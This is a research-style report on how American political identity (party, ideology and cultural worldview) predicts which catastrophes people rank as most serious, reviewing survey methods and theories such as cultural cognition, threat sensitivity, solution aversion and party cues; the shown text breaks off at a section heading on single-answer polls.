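# How political identity predicts which catastrophes people rank as most serious

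## What it means to rank catastrophes, and how political identity is measured

Research on risk perception studies how people judge dangers, including ones they have never experienced. Two citizens can follow the same news and accept the same facts yet disagree about which disaster should worry their country most, and in the United States their politics often predicts the disagreement. To rank one catastrophe above another, a person has to judge how likely each is, how soon it might come, whom it would hurt and whether anything can stop it, and on most of those points the evidence leaves room for values and loyalties. These rankings matter because governments have limited money and attention, and a threat that worries only one party's supporters can drop off the agenda when that party loses office.

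Five catastrophes recur in polls and campaigns. Fears about artificial intelligence (AI) centre on machines more capable than people that escape human control, or that help a small group build weapons or seize power. Climate change is the warming that greenhouse gases cause, and people who fear it expect deadly heat, failed harvests and rising seas. A pandemic is an infectious disease that spreads across the world, whether it comes from nature or a laboratory. Nuclear war would kill by blast, fire and fallout, and possibly by famine if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun. Demographic risk covers different and sometimes opposite fears about population change, namely too few births, too many people, or migration on a scale that would remake a country.

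The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002 for a threat that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A war or epidemic that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet this definition if societies recovered. A permanent worldwide tyranny might meet it without any mass death. Because the term is jargon, the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom led, suggested that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase for the public, though it leaves out threats that would ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. Pollsters often ask less precise questions, such as whether a threat is serious. Someone who calls falling birth rates a grave danger to the country may not expect them to cause human extinction, so answers about national danger and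 extinction do not belong in one ranking.

### Three measures of political identity

American parties have no dues-paying members, so party identification means the party a person says they belong to or lean towards. The polling company YouGov first asks, "Generally speaking, do you think of yourself as a ...?" and offers Democrat, Republican, independent, "other" and "not sure". People who choose a party then say whether they are strong or not very strong supporters. Everyone else says whether they feel closer to one party or the other. Many pollsters and academics use this sequence, which they call the Michigan measure.

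According to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*, 45% of American adults called themselves independents in 2025 and 27% chose each party, but only 10% still leaned to neither party when asked a follow-up question. YouGov finds that about 20% lean to neither, and Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, found 8% in 2023. Pew attributes such differences partly to question wording and to whether people answer an interviewer or fill in a form. Independents who lean toward a party usually resemble its partisans. In one YouGov poll, 92% of those leaning Democratic strongly disapproved of President Trump's performance, compared with 93% of strong Democrats. Pew therefore counts leaners as party supporters. A pollster who counts them as independents will report on a smaller and somewhat different set of "Republicans".

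Ideology is where people place themselves between liberal and conservative. Gallup uses a scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative", and in 2025 35% of adults chose a conservative label, 28% a liberal one and 33% "moderate". Party and ideology overlap but don't match exactly. Among Republicans, 77% were conservative and 20% moderate, while among Democrats, 59% were liberal, 32% moderate and 8% conservative. Comparing only liberals with conservatives leaves out the moderates, who make up about a third of Democrats and a fifth of Republicans and whose views are presumably closest together. Also, not everyone who accepts the word "conservative" defines it the same way.

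Cultural worldview is a person's preference for how society should be ordered. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, developed the best-known American scales for his work on cultural cognition, the thesis that people judge risks in ways that fit and reinforce their worldview. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* uses two scales. On the first, which runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism, respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country". The second runs from individualism to communitarianism and includes statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives". Researchers reverse the scores of statements worded in the opposite direction, then combine the answers to give each person a position on both scales. The combinations define four worldviews. For example, hierarchical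 individualists accept differences of rank and want people left to look after themselves, while egalitarian communitarians reject rank and expect society to look after its members.

Kahan and colleagues built the scales from interviews with Americans, and Kahan suspects they would perform poorly if simply translated for another country. Comparisons with Britain or elsewhere need statements suited to each country.

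Worldview overlaps only modestly with ordinary politics. The Cultural Cognition Project (2011), Kahan's research group, puts the correlation with conservatism at about 0.4 for hierarchy and 0.25 for individualism, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Conservatism therefore shares about 16% of its variation with hierarchy and 6% with individualism. In the group's *Politically nonpartisan folks are culturally polarized on climate change*, the average hierarchical individualist is an independent who leans Republican and feels only "slightly conservative", and the average egalitarian communitarian is equally moderate on the liberal side. Their party and ideology would suggest only a small difference over climate change, but they were further apart than the group's statistical model predicted for a plain "liberal Democrat" and a plain "conservative Republican".

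One reason is that party and ideology predict best among people who know a lot about politics. Someone who pays little attention may have firm feelings about authority and fairness but only a vague idea of what a conservative is supposed to think. However, several statements in the worldview scales, such as those about free markets and regulation, are close to being political opinions themselves. It is less surprising that people who dislike regulation doubt a danger that is usually addressed by regulation. The scales do improve prediction, but some of the gain may come from asking about closely related opinions.

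The choice of measure also matters for attitudes to AI. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American study, found that identifying as a Republican or a Democrat was related to none of its outcomes, including general concern, support for development and the balance of risks and benefits. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023) and found that individualism and egalitarianism helped to predict attitudes to AI. Whether a researcher finds a link between politics and these attitudes might therefore depend on whether the survey asks about party or worldview. The contrast is suggestive at most, because the two studies also asked about different things. A null result for party can also arise because the analysis already includes something related to party, such as trust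 in institutions.

### Rating, ranking and salience

A rating question concerns one threat taken alone: how serious is it, on some scale? A ranking question makes people choose between threats. The two can give opposite impressions of the same opinions, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two groups of voters rate each catastrophe from 0 (no danger) to 10 (extreme danger), with these averages:

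| Catastrophe | Group A: rating | Group A: rank | Group B: rating | Group B: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 9.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 5 |
| Pandemics | 8.0 | 2 | 5.0 | 4 |
| AI | 7.0 | 3 | 7.0 | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 6.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Population change | 3.0 | 5 | 6.0 | 3 |

Both groups consider AI equally dangerous. A pollster who asked people to rate each threat would find no difference between the groups on AI, while one who asked them to rank the threats would find that AI is Group B's top fear and only Group A's third. AI ranks lower in Group A because the group rates climate change and pandemics even higher, though a careless headline might say that Group A is relaxed about AI. Ranks can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If Group A's rating of pandemics fell from 8.0 to 6.8, AI would climb to second place although nobody had become more afraid of it. A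 rise in Group A's rating of AI from 7.0 to 7.9, with the other ratings unchanged, would leave AI in third place.

Ranking forces people who see two dangers as equal to invent a difference, while rating lets people avoid hard choices. Krosnick and Alwin's *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* tested this explanation for rating's weakness on answers that 466 American adults gave to the General Social Survey in 1980. The survey questions were about the qualities people value, but the temptation to rate everything as very important should be at least as strong with disasters. Alwin and Krosnick's earlier paper, *The measurement of values in surveys*, found that ratings and rankings put items in a similar order for the public as a whole, but that the patterns of difference between individuals depended on the method. This is a problem for research on politics and fear, which studies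 differences between individuals.

Small changes in what people are asked to rate can also change the results. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, an "act of God" ranked sixth by how many people were concerned about it and third by how many thought it likely. In the same poll, 43% said they were concerned about humanity ending, but 66% later said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Naming a vivid cause apparently raises worry, so comparisons between groups who answered the same question are more trustworthy than the level of any single rating.

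Salience is how much an issue affects what people pay attention to and how they vote, as distinct from what they believe about it. Good Authority, a political science site, explains that salience is relative because time and attention are limited, so thinking more about one issue leaves less for others. In the example, AI is likely to be more salient for Group B, even though its members' beliefs about AI are no more negative than Group A's.

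Salience is difficult to measure. Pollsters traditionally ask for the "most important problem" facing the country, which mixes up how much an issue matters with how badly things are going. A voter may care most about nuclear peace but never mention it in a year when peace seems secure. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared this question with one about the "most important issue", got strikingly similar answers, and concluded that an effective measure of importance "remains elusive". Declared priorities also don't reliably translate into votes. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, found that the issues people call important to them play an insignificant extra role in their choice of candidate. A ranking of fears is therefore better evidence of people's abstract priorities than of what will sway an election.

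Political identity may affect only part of how people rank catastrophes. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale (2025) found that Americans on the left and right largely agree on how bad a problem is for a person who suffers it. They differ on how severe it is for society and whether government should prioritize it. This difference did not appear in the United Kingdom, so the American pattern may not be universal.

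### How far to trust a partisan gap

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between two parties' supporters on the same question. If 70% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans call a threat serious, the gap is 25 points. Part of any gap may be due to chance, since pollsters interview a sample rather than the whole population. A margin of error of plus or minus 3 points at the usual 95% level means that about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the survey would land within 3 points of the true figure.

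A poll's margin of error depends mainly on how many people answer. For a result near 50%, it is roughly 98 divided by the square root of that number. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives a margin of 3 points for a simple random sample of 1,067 people and 8 points for a subgroup of 160 people within it. If 27% of those 1,067 people are Democrats and 27% are Republicans, each party has about 288 respondents and a margin of nearly 6 points. The gap between the parties contains the errors of both groups, but independent errors partly cancel, so its margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or about 8 points. The margin on a change in the gap from one such poll to the next is close to 12 points. Counting leaners as party supporters enlarges the groups and lowers the margin on a single gap to about 6 points, while weighting, which adjusts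 a sample to resemble the population, raises it again. A gap of 5 points in one ordinary poll is therefore weak evidence of any difference between the parties, and several polls that agree are much stronger evidence than one striking result.

A larger sample does not fix a bad method of finding respondents. Researchers recruit a probability panel by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that includes nearly everyone and inviting the people they reach. People volunteer for opt-in samples, often through advertisements or websites that pay for answers. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three of each kind in 2021 against 28 official benchmarks, such as census figures. The average error was 2.6 points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error reached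 11.2 points on the benchmarks available for that group. Good Morning America's *How pollsters are (and aren't) fighting fraud* describes an opt-in poll in which 20% of respondents under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, and reports that Pew found 3% when it repeated the question with a probability sample.

Much of the error comes from bogus respondents, who click through for the reward. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports on a November 2024 survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents, 10% of whom claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Pew found that bogus respondents tend to say yes to everything, which would inflate concern about every threat. Inattentive ones favour answers near the top of a list, by 7 points on average across 13 questions, which could distort a ranking unless the pollster shuffles the options. People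 who said yes to ten or more questions claimed to have voted for Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points. If some of them also call themselves Republicans, they could make Republicans appear to have fears they don't have.

Trap questions and automatic screening removed part of the problem, but checking names against voter records made it slightly worse, because it excluded honest people who would not give their address. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns that AI-run fake respondents are becoming more sophisticated. All three probability panels in Pew's comparison overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that they contain too many politically engaged people. Since party predicts opinion best among such people, these panels may exaggerate partisan gaps somewhat. Polls about AI need particular caution, because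 a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing, and that few high-quality studies track opinion over the years.

### Correlation and cause

Even a large, well-measured partisan gap does not show that belonging to a party makes people fear a particular catastrophe. Someone already alarmed by climate change may join the party that promises to act on it. Another factor, such as age, religion, education or where someone grew up, may shape both the party and the fear. Kahan's group treats ideology and worldview as alternative measures of one unobserved disposition, in which case it makes little sense to ask which of the two is the true cause.

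People also move between party groups. Counting independents who lean toward a party, Gallup found Republicans 4 points ahead of Democrats in the last quarter of 2024 and 8 points behind a year later, mostly because independents with weak attachments changed sides. If the Republicans most worried about pandemics left, average worry among those who remained would fall even though nobody's views about pandemics had changed. To tell such effects apart, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly, or show randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers.

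## Why political identity might shape fear: theories and worldview surveys

A partisan gap that grew out of people's ideas about the good society would be hard to close, but one that opened because party leaders took opposite positions could close or reverse if the leaders changed their minds. Researchers have offered several explanations for these gaps. The explanations overlap, and more than one may be true, but they make different predictions about which catastrophes each side will fear.

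### Cultural theory

In *Purity and Danger* (1966), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas concluded that people use the idea of contamination to defend an order they value. Shoes are not dirty in themselves, she observed, but most people would call them dirty on a dining table. She also described societies that blamed adultery or disloyalty for epidemics and natural disasters, a belief that gave everyone a practical reason to enforce the moral rules. *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (Kahan and Braman, 2006) traces modern research back to her book.

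Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the idea to modern technology in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that once people agree an activity endangers everyone, they can justify restricting it and blaming those who engage in it. Beliefs about danger therefore strengthen some ways of life and weaken others. People tend to adopt the beliefs that support their own way of life, so each way of life has its own set of dangers to fear and to ignore. On this view, a dispute over how much harm a factory does is partly about how people should live together.

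Douglas classified ways of life on two dimensions. "Grid" is how much rank and fixed categories such as sex or family determine what a person may do, and "group" is how much people depend on one another. Kahan tried to measure these dimensions with two worldview scales, hierarchy–egalitarianism for grid and individualism–communitarianism for group.

Environmental danger is the standard example. Individualists value commerce and industry, so they have a motive to dismiss climate warnings that would give governments a reason to restrict them. Hierarchs have a motive to dismiss warnings of environmental disaster because these imply that the people in charge have failed. Egalitarian communitarians see commerce and industry as sources of inequality and selfishness, so they readily believe that these activities do harm. Kahan's favourite illustration is the Marlboro Man, a rancher who resents outside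 interference but runs his own ranch by strict rank. He is as capable of fear as any environmentalist, but he worries that social deviance will bring disorder rather than about the methane from his cattle.

Applying the theory to the other four catastrophes takes some guesswork. Hierarchs should fear a pandemic more if they blame it on foreigners or sexual behaviour, and egalitarians if they blame it on industrial farming. Egalitarians might blame generals and arms manufacturers for the danger of nuclear war, while hierarchs might trust the chain of command. Hierarchs should worry about migration and about falling birth rates, which they may see as a sign that the traditional family is declining. Egalitarians who blame overconsumption should worry more about overpopulation. AI should alarm egalitarians if they see it as a product of very rich companies, while individualists should welcome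 it as a success of private enterprise. However, an AI system that helped a government spy on its citizens could reverse that.

### From worldview to belief

Douglas and Wildavsky held that people believe certain things about danger because those beliefs sustain their way of life. Many social scientists distrust this kind of explanation because it treats a group as if it had purposes and could shape its members' opinions to serve them. Kahan and his collaborators kept the prediction that beliefs about danger match ways of life, but their theory, cultural cognition, explains the match through ordinary psychology.

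Kahan and Braman describe several mechanisms. People find it uncomfortable to believe that something they admire is harmful, so they avoid the thought. They also judge an activity's danger partly by how they feel about it, and their values shape those feelings. The most important mechanism is trust. Hardly anyone can work out for themselves whether polluted groundwater causes leukaemia, so most people have to take somebody's word for it, and they tend to trust people who share their values.

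This process can reinforce itself. If slightly more than half of a group starts out doubting a danger, its members will hear more arguments for doubt than for worry. Some will change their minds, and others will keep their worries to themselves to avoid disapproval, which makes the doubters look more numerous than they are. Two groups that begin slightly apart can end up far apart, even if everybody in both is trying to find the truth.

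Kahan and Braman summarise the idea as culture being prior to facts, meaning that people's values influence which evidence they find credible. In *Weekend update*, a later post on his research group's website, Kahan says he is happy for people to keep calling the thesis a "conjecture".

### The National Risk and Culture Survey

The survey that did most to establish cultural cognition ran from June to September 2004. Interviewers called random American phone numbers and questioned 1,844 adults, about 42% of those eligible. Respondents reacted to 32 statements about how society should work, 16 for each of two worldview scales, and said how serious they considered nuclear power, global warming and pollution. In *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005) averaged those three answers into one score for environmental concern.

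Hierarchical individualists scored 2.80 on average and egalitarian communitarians 3.35. The difference is nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread), which is large for opinion research.

The researchers' main interest was a puzzle known as the white male effect. In many American surveys, white men worry less than white women and less than black people of either sex about a long list of hazards. Education doesn't explain the difference, and a similar gap between the sexes exists among scientists who specialise in risk. Earlier work had traced the effect to about a third of white men, who dismiss nearly every risk. Kahan and colleagues suspected that these were the men with the most to lose. If industry and its leaders confer status on hierarchical and individualistic white men, an accusation that industry is dangerous threatens that status. The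 scores for environmental concern broke down like this:

| | Hierarchical individualist | Hierarchical communitarian | Egalitarian individualist | Egalitarian communitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Among people with egalitarian communitarian views, white men were almost as worried as everyone else. The gap between men and women was concentrated among people with hierarchical views, and it disappeared from the statistical model once the researchers accounted separately for white hierarchical men. These results fit the theory, but black respondents were worried overall, and worldview made no significant difference to their concern. Only about 12 of the 153 black men and 28 of the 254 black women were hierarchical individualists,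 so the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Still, its evidence for cultural cognition comes mostly from white Americans.

The survey also gives an idea of how much worldviews explain beyond party and ideology. A model that used sex, race, age, income, education, taste for risk, ideology and party accounted for 21% of the variation in environmental concern. Adding the two worldview scales raised this to 27%. Kahan and colleagues describe the six-point gain as an improvement of nearly 30%, which is correct relative to 21%, but almost three-quarters of the variation remained unexplained.

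According to the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of the survey, worldviews predicted risk perceptions better than any other characteristic, including political affiliation. For environmental risk, this was true of hierarchy but not individualism. On a common scale where 0 means no effect, hierarchy had an effect of 0.27, party 0.18 and individualism 0.09. Individualism had half the effect of party, even though it should give people the most direct reason to doubt environmental danger. The effect of ideology fell from 0.19 to 0.06 once the model included the worldviews, probably because the ideology and worldview scales measure much of the same thing.

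The researchers included questions about abortion to test whether the theory could also explain fears held by the other side. They expected hierarchical women to be most convinced that abortion endangers a woman's health, because motherhood is a source of status for them. Kahan and Braman report that people who doubted that gun control prevents violence were also likely to doubt the danger of global warming and to believe that abortion is medically risky. Because the three questions have no logical connection, a common disposition is the natural explanation for this pattern.

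### Identity-protective cognition

Kahan argues that even an intelligent person often has an interest in letting values decide a question of fact. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) imagine a hierarchical individualist at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who starts expressing anxiety about the climate. His colleagues might shun him. An English professor in Boston who told her colleagues that climate change was a hoax could expect similar treatment. Neither person's opinion noticeably affects the climate, because one voter or consumer has too little influence, but it may have a big effect on their friendships. Each is better off sharing the group's view, even though everybody suffers if the whole population reasons this way.

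Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to reason in ways that protect one's place in a group. The Cultural Cognition Project contrasts it with two other accounts of biased reasoning, one that attributes bias to quick, intuitive thinking and another that holds that conservatives are more biased than liberals. If quick thinking were the cause, people who are good at careful reasoning should come closer to agreement. Under identity-protective cognition, they may disagree more, because they are better at finding evidence for their side and explaining away the rest.

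The 2012 study tested whether ignorance explains low concern about climate change. Its 1,540 participants, all American adults, answered science quiz questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and fourteen mathematical word problems. They also rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Hierarchical individualists gave it an average of 3.15 and egalitarian communitarians 7.4. People who scored higher on the tests worried slightly less, the opposite of what the ignorance explanation predicts. The correlations with concern were −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy (skill with numbers).

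The small overall decline combined opposite trends in two groups. As the combined test score rose, concern rose among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the highest scorers, and the researchers found the same pattern for nuclear power.

This well-known result is easy to exaggerate. A correlation of −0.12 means test scores account for a little over 1% of the differences in concern among hierarchical individualists. The gap between the two worldviews is large, and it changes little, relative to its size, with knowledge. A single survey also can't show that knowledge causes polarization. Knowledgeable people probably follow politics more closely, so they may have heard more of what their own side's leaders say about the climate. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation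 provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

Identity protection predicts that the political sides will differ in how much they fear a danger when opinions about it have come to signal group membership, and that the gap will be widest among the best informed. It doesn't predict which side will fear which catastrophe. Alarm about climate change already signals group membership in the United States, so the theory predicts a large gap on that issue. Under the theory, the public could stay undivided over pandemics, nuclear war, population change or AI as long as people's friends wouldn't think less of them for worrying or not worrying.

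### How much worldviews explain

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it gives a better idea of the size of these effects than any single survey. *Cultural worldviews and environmental risk perceptions* (Xue, Hine and colleagues, 2014) combined 67 results from 15,660 people. Concern about the environment correlated at 0.25 with egalitarianism, −0.18 with hierarchy and −0.17 with individualism. Each taken alone, egalitarianism therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in concern, and hierarchy and individualism for about 3% each. The directions are the ones Douglas and Wildavsky expected, but Xue and colleagues call the effects "quite modest". The effects also varied with the hazard, the worldview measure and the place of the study.

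When American researchers asked people about their personal risk from ten hazards, Kahan's worldview scales improved on demographic predictions by a medium amount for climate change. The improvement was small for four other hazards, including the Ebola virus, and even smaller for the remaining five. Climate change may be the theory's best case, and so a poor guide to how much worldviews shape fears of AI or nuclear war.

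The scales also work less well outside the United States. Kahan reports that an older set of scales, by Wildavsky's student Karl Dake, did badly when researchers simply translated it into other languages. He adds that even the original version let the same person score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. In *Cultural worldviews and climate change*, Xue, Hine and colleagues surveyed 515 Beijing residents using statements from Dake's and Kahan's scales and found that the answers sorted into four dimensions instead of two.

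For *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions*, Lord (2018) wrote new statements to measure worldviews in Britain, tested them in interviews and a pilot survey, and gave them to a nationally representative sample of 1,533 people. The resulting scales broadly predicted people's fears in the expected directions, which supports the claim that the theory applies beyond America.

Even among Americans, the two scales may not measure separate things. Douglas's scheme needs them to be largely independent, so that all four combinations of views occur often. Their correlation was about 0.3 in Kahan's early American samples and rose to about 0.4, and sometimes above 0.5, in later ones. It was 0.74 in one American online sample, meaning the scales shared more than half their variation, but only 0.22 in an Australian sample. At 0.74, most people are either hierarchical and individualist or egalitarian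 and communitarian, and worldview is hard to distinguish from an ordinary left–right scale. American politics has become more polarized since the early samples, so the worldviews themselves may have moved closer to the parties.

The most serious objection is circularity. The psychologist Sander van der Linden argues that the thesis comes close to explaining a set of opinions by the same opinions. If statements about regulation and equality are already close to political opinions, it isn't obvious that "culture" explains anything.

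Kahan replies that the statements are only indicators of an unobserved disposition. Just as measles causes both a rash and a fever, one disposition can produce both a person's answers about welfare and their doubts about the climate. This addresses the charge that the theory is empty, because the scales could have failed to predict people's fears, and for several hazards they barely predicted them.

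Kahan argues in *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that what people say they "believe" about climate change may express who they are as well as what they know. If so, their survey answers are another sign of their worldview, which weakens the claim that worldview causes their fears. Worldview scales may predict fears well without showing how people came to have them.

The two camps also disagreed over how to frame the question. In *Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma*, van der Linden and colleagues (2017) rejected the idea that researchers must choose between people's values and their understanding of the science. Kahan and Carpenter replied that both sides agreed on the need for more field studies.

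An experiment that changed people's worldviews and then measured their fears would help show whether one causes the other. Lord tried this with 594 people, using reminders of death and of egalitarian values to make them more egalitarian. Neither their worldviews nor their fears changed, so the experiment couldn't answer the question.

### Are conservatives more sensitive to threat?

An older explanation is based on personality. Many psychologists have argued that conservatism, which they define as resistance to change and acceptance of inequality, appeals to people who feel threatened, because familiar customs and strong authorities reassure them. If so, conservatives should be more fearful than liberals, whatever the danger.

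The most famous evidence comes from a 2008 experiment in *Science*, in which Oxley and colleagues showed 46 people in Nebraska frightening pictures, such as a spider on a person's face, and measured changes in how well their skin conducted electricity. Conservatives' skin reacted more strongly. The result was widely reported as a sign that political differences have biological roots.

Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues (2020), in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, found no such difference among 352 people in the United States and 81 in the Netherlands. They then registered a plan to repeat the original experiment as closely as they could, using the original pictures, which Oxley's team supplied. They again found no difference among 202 people in Philadelphia. Because the effect did not appear in this larger sample, the original result from 46 people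 was probably due to chance.

The failure to find a link between politics and skin responses may not extend to the fears people report. According to the British Psychological Society, researchers in Denmark and the United States found that people who reported stronger reactions to threatening pictures had more conservative views on social questions, even though their bodily responses showed no reliable link to politics. In *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right*, Dong, Lucifora and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies, counted 11 that supported a link between conservatism and sensitivity to threat, and judged the link to be modest. Counting studies is a crude method because it gives small experiments as much weight as large ones and leaves out unpublished studies that found no link.

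Landau-Wells and Saxe (2020) point out that many of these studies use terrorism to measure fear of physical harm, and sexual behaviour to measure disgust. Liberals might react just as strongly to climate change or corporate greed. If researchers pick dangers that mostly worry conservatives, they will conclude that conservatives worry more.

The widest test of this idea, *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat* (Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues, 2020), used the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The analysis covered 60,378 people in 56 countries, surveyed between 2010 and 2014. It compared six kinds of threat (violence, unsafe neighbourhoods, police interference, economic insecurity, poverty and government surveillance) with five measures of political belief, which makes 30 possible links. People who felt more threatened were more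 right-wing in six of these and more left-wing in nine. The other 15 showed no clear relationship.

On average, worry about war and terrorism was associated with right-wing identification, especially in the United States. In Kazakhstan, it was associated with left-wing identification nearly as strongly. Americans who worried about any of the other five threats were, if anything, slightly to the left. An American researcher who asked only about war and terrorism would have found support for the old theory. Brandt and colleagues tested 26 country characteristics, including corruption and climate, and found few that explained why the results differed.

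In an American survey about 73 fears, people on the right were more afraid of illegal immigration, gun control and government corruption, and people on the left were more afraid of climate change, pollution and overpopulation. This is the clearest sign that both sides have fears about population, and that the word "population" in a poll would mean different things to each.

Bomm, Bergmann and Bakker (2026), in *Threat and Worry (Often) Go Together; Salience Stands Apart*, analysed a Dutch survey in which 1,863 people rated twelve issues in late 2022. Right-wing respondents felt more threatened by the arrival of asylum seekers, with a correlation of 0.41 between ideology and threat. Left-wing respondents felt more threatened by climate change and Covid-19. Feeling threatened by the war in Ukraine, the closest item to nuclear war, was unrelated to ideology.

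Bomm and colleagues also asked how important each issue was, and these answers correlated more strongly with ideology (0.23 on average) than feelings of threat did (0.14). So left and right may differ more over which dangers deserve priority than over how frightened they are. They asked all the importance questions before those about worry and threat, which might have influenced the answers, and their sample was older and better educated than the Dutch population.

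If conservatives are more sensitive to every threat, as the general version of the theory holds, they should rate all five catastrophes as more serious than liberals do. They might still put them in the same order, because adding one point to every rating doesn't change the ranking. The general version is therefore little help in predicting which catastrophe people rank first, even if it is correct. The revised version predicts that the left will rank climate change and pandemics higher than the right does, and that the right will rank migration higher. The evidence on nuclear war is mixed, and the theory makes no prediction about AI without survey data.

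### Solution aversion

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) argue in *Solution Aversion* that a warning usually comes with a remedy, and that if the remedy offends someone's values, the easiest way to resist it is to decide that the problem is small or doesn't exist. In *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), a Duke University announcement, Campbell says, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

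Doubting a problem because you dislike its solution is a logical mistake, since whether a carbon tax is a good idea has no bearing on whether the planet is warming. The mistake is easy to make, and Campbell and Kay expected to find it on both the left and the right. They argue that Republicans are sceptical of environmental science partly because the best-known remedies involve regulation. They also report that people who favour gun control were sceptical about a crime problem when its solution conflicted with that view.

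Solution aversion resembles cultural theory's explanation of why individualists doubt environmental dangers, but it requires no group or general worldview, and it should disappear when the remedy changes. Someone who denies a problem because the remedy is a new tax should be more willing to accept that the problem exists if the remedy is a new technology. Experiments that test this prediction are covered later in the report.

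The predictions for the five catastrophes therefore depend on which remedy people have in mind. Conservatives should discount climate change if they expect regulation, and pandemics if they expect lockdowns. Liberals would have a reason to doubt the danger of a pandemic if the proposed answer were to close the borders. Conservatives should doubt the danger of nuclear war when the remedy is disarmament, and liberals should doubt it when the remedy is a larger arsenal. Liberals who hear about falling birth rates mostly from people who want women to stay at home should doubt that the fall matters. A warning about AI ought to meet more resistance on the right if it comes with a new federal regulator than if it comes with a plan to keep dangerous technology away from foreign rivals.

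### Party cues

The simplest explanation is that people adopt the position of the party they already trust, because few have time to study nuclear strategy or virology. This explanation requires no link between a danger and a person's values. Supporters of both parties hear the same message when their leaders agree about a danger, so they differ little. When the leaders disagree, their supporters divide too, starting with those who follow politics most closely.

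Party cues resemble the trust mechanism that Kahan and Braman describe, but they depend on trust in different people. In cultural cognition, people trust neighbours, clergy, colleagues and others who share their values, and would stop trusting anyone who abandoned those values. A party leader, by contrast, can change position suddenly and take many supporters along. Party cues therefore predict the timing of a gap better than its direction, since the gap should appear after leaders diverge and could reverse if they swapped sides.

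The theory doesn't explain why leaders take the positions they do. Politicians usually try to anticipate what their supporters will accept, so a Republican who depends on voters who dislike regulation has a good reason to be sceptical about climate change. Voters' values might then shape the partisan gap through leaders' choices, even if most voters are only following their leaders. Voters may also have had these fears first and chosen a party that shared them, so evidence about the order of events is important.

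### Comparing the predictions

Researchers have studied climate change more than any other catastrophe, but it is the least useful for choosing between these explanations because nearly all of them predict that the left will worry more about it, given that the usual remedy is regulation and that Democratic leaders have raised the alarm. Only general sensitivity to threat predicts the opposite. The predictions differ more for the other catastrophes, where blame, remedies and leaders' positions are less settled. The table shows which side each explanation predicts will worry more. The entries for pandemics, nuclear war, population change and AI are mostly inferred from the theories, and "left" and "right" correspond only roughly to the cultural worldviews.

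| Explanation | Climate change | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Population change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural worldview | Left | Depends on whom people blame | Left, if people blame generals and arms makers | Right on births and migration, left on overpopulation | Left, if people blame rich companies |
| Identity protection | Left, most clearly among the well informed | Neither, unless worry becomes a badge | Neither, unless worry becomes a badge | Neither, unless worry becomes a badge | Neither, unless worry becomes a badge |
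| General sensitivity to threat | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Sensitivity by type of threat | Left | Left | Right or neither | Right on migration, left on overpopulation | No prediction |
| Solution aversion | Left, if the remedy is regulation | Left for lockdowns, right for closed borders | Left for disarmament, right for a larger arsenal | Right for border control or traditional families | Left for regulation, right for measures against foreign rivals |
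| Party cues | Follows the leaders | Follows the leaders | Follows the leaders | Follows the leaders | Follows the leaders |

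## Surveys that make people choose between catastrophes

Polls that make people choose among several catastrophes can help decide between explanations for partisan fear, because they show which danger each party's supporters put ahead of the others. Some let people pick one answer from a list, some allow up to three, and a few have people name threats themselves. The format hardly affects the partisan gap on climate change, but it may greatly affect the gap on nuclear war.

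### Polls that allow one answer

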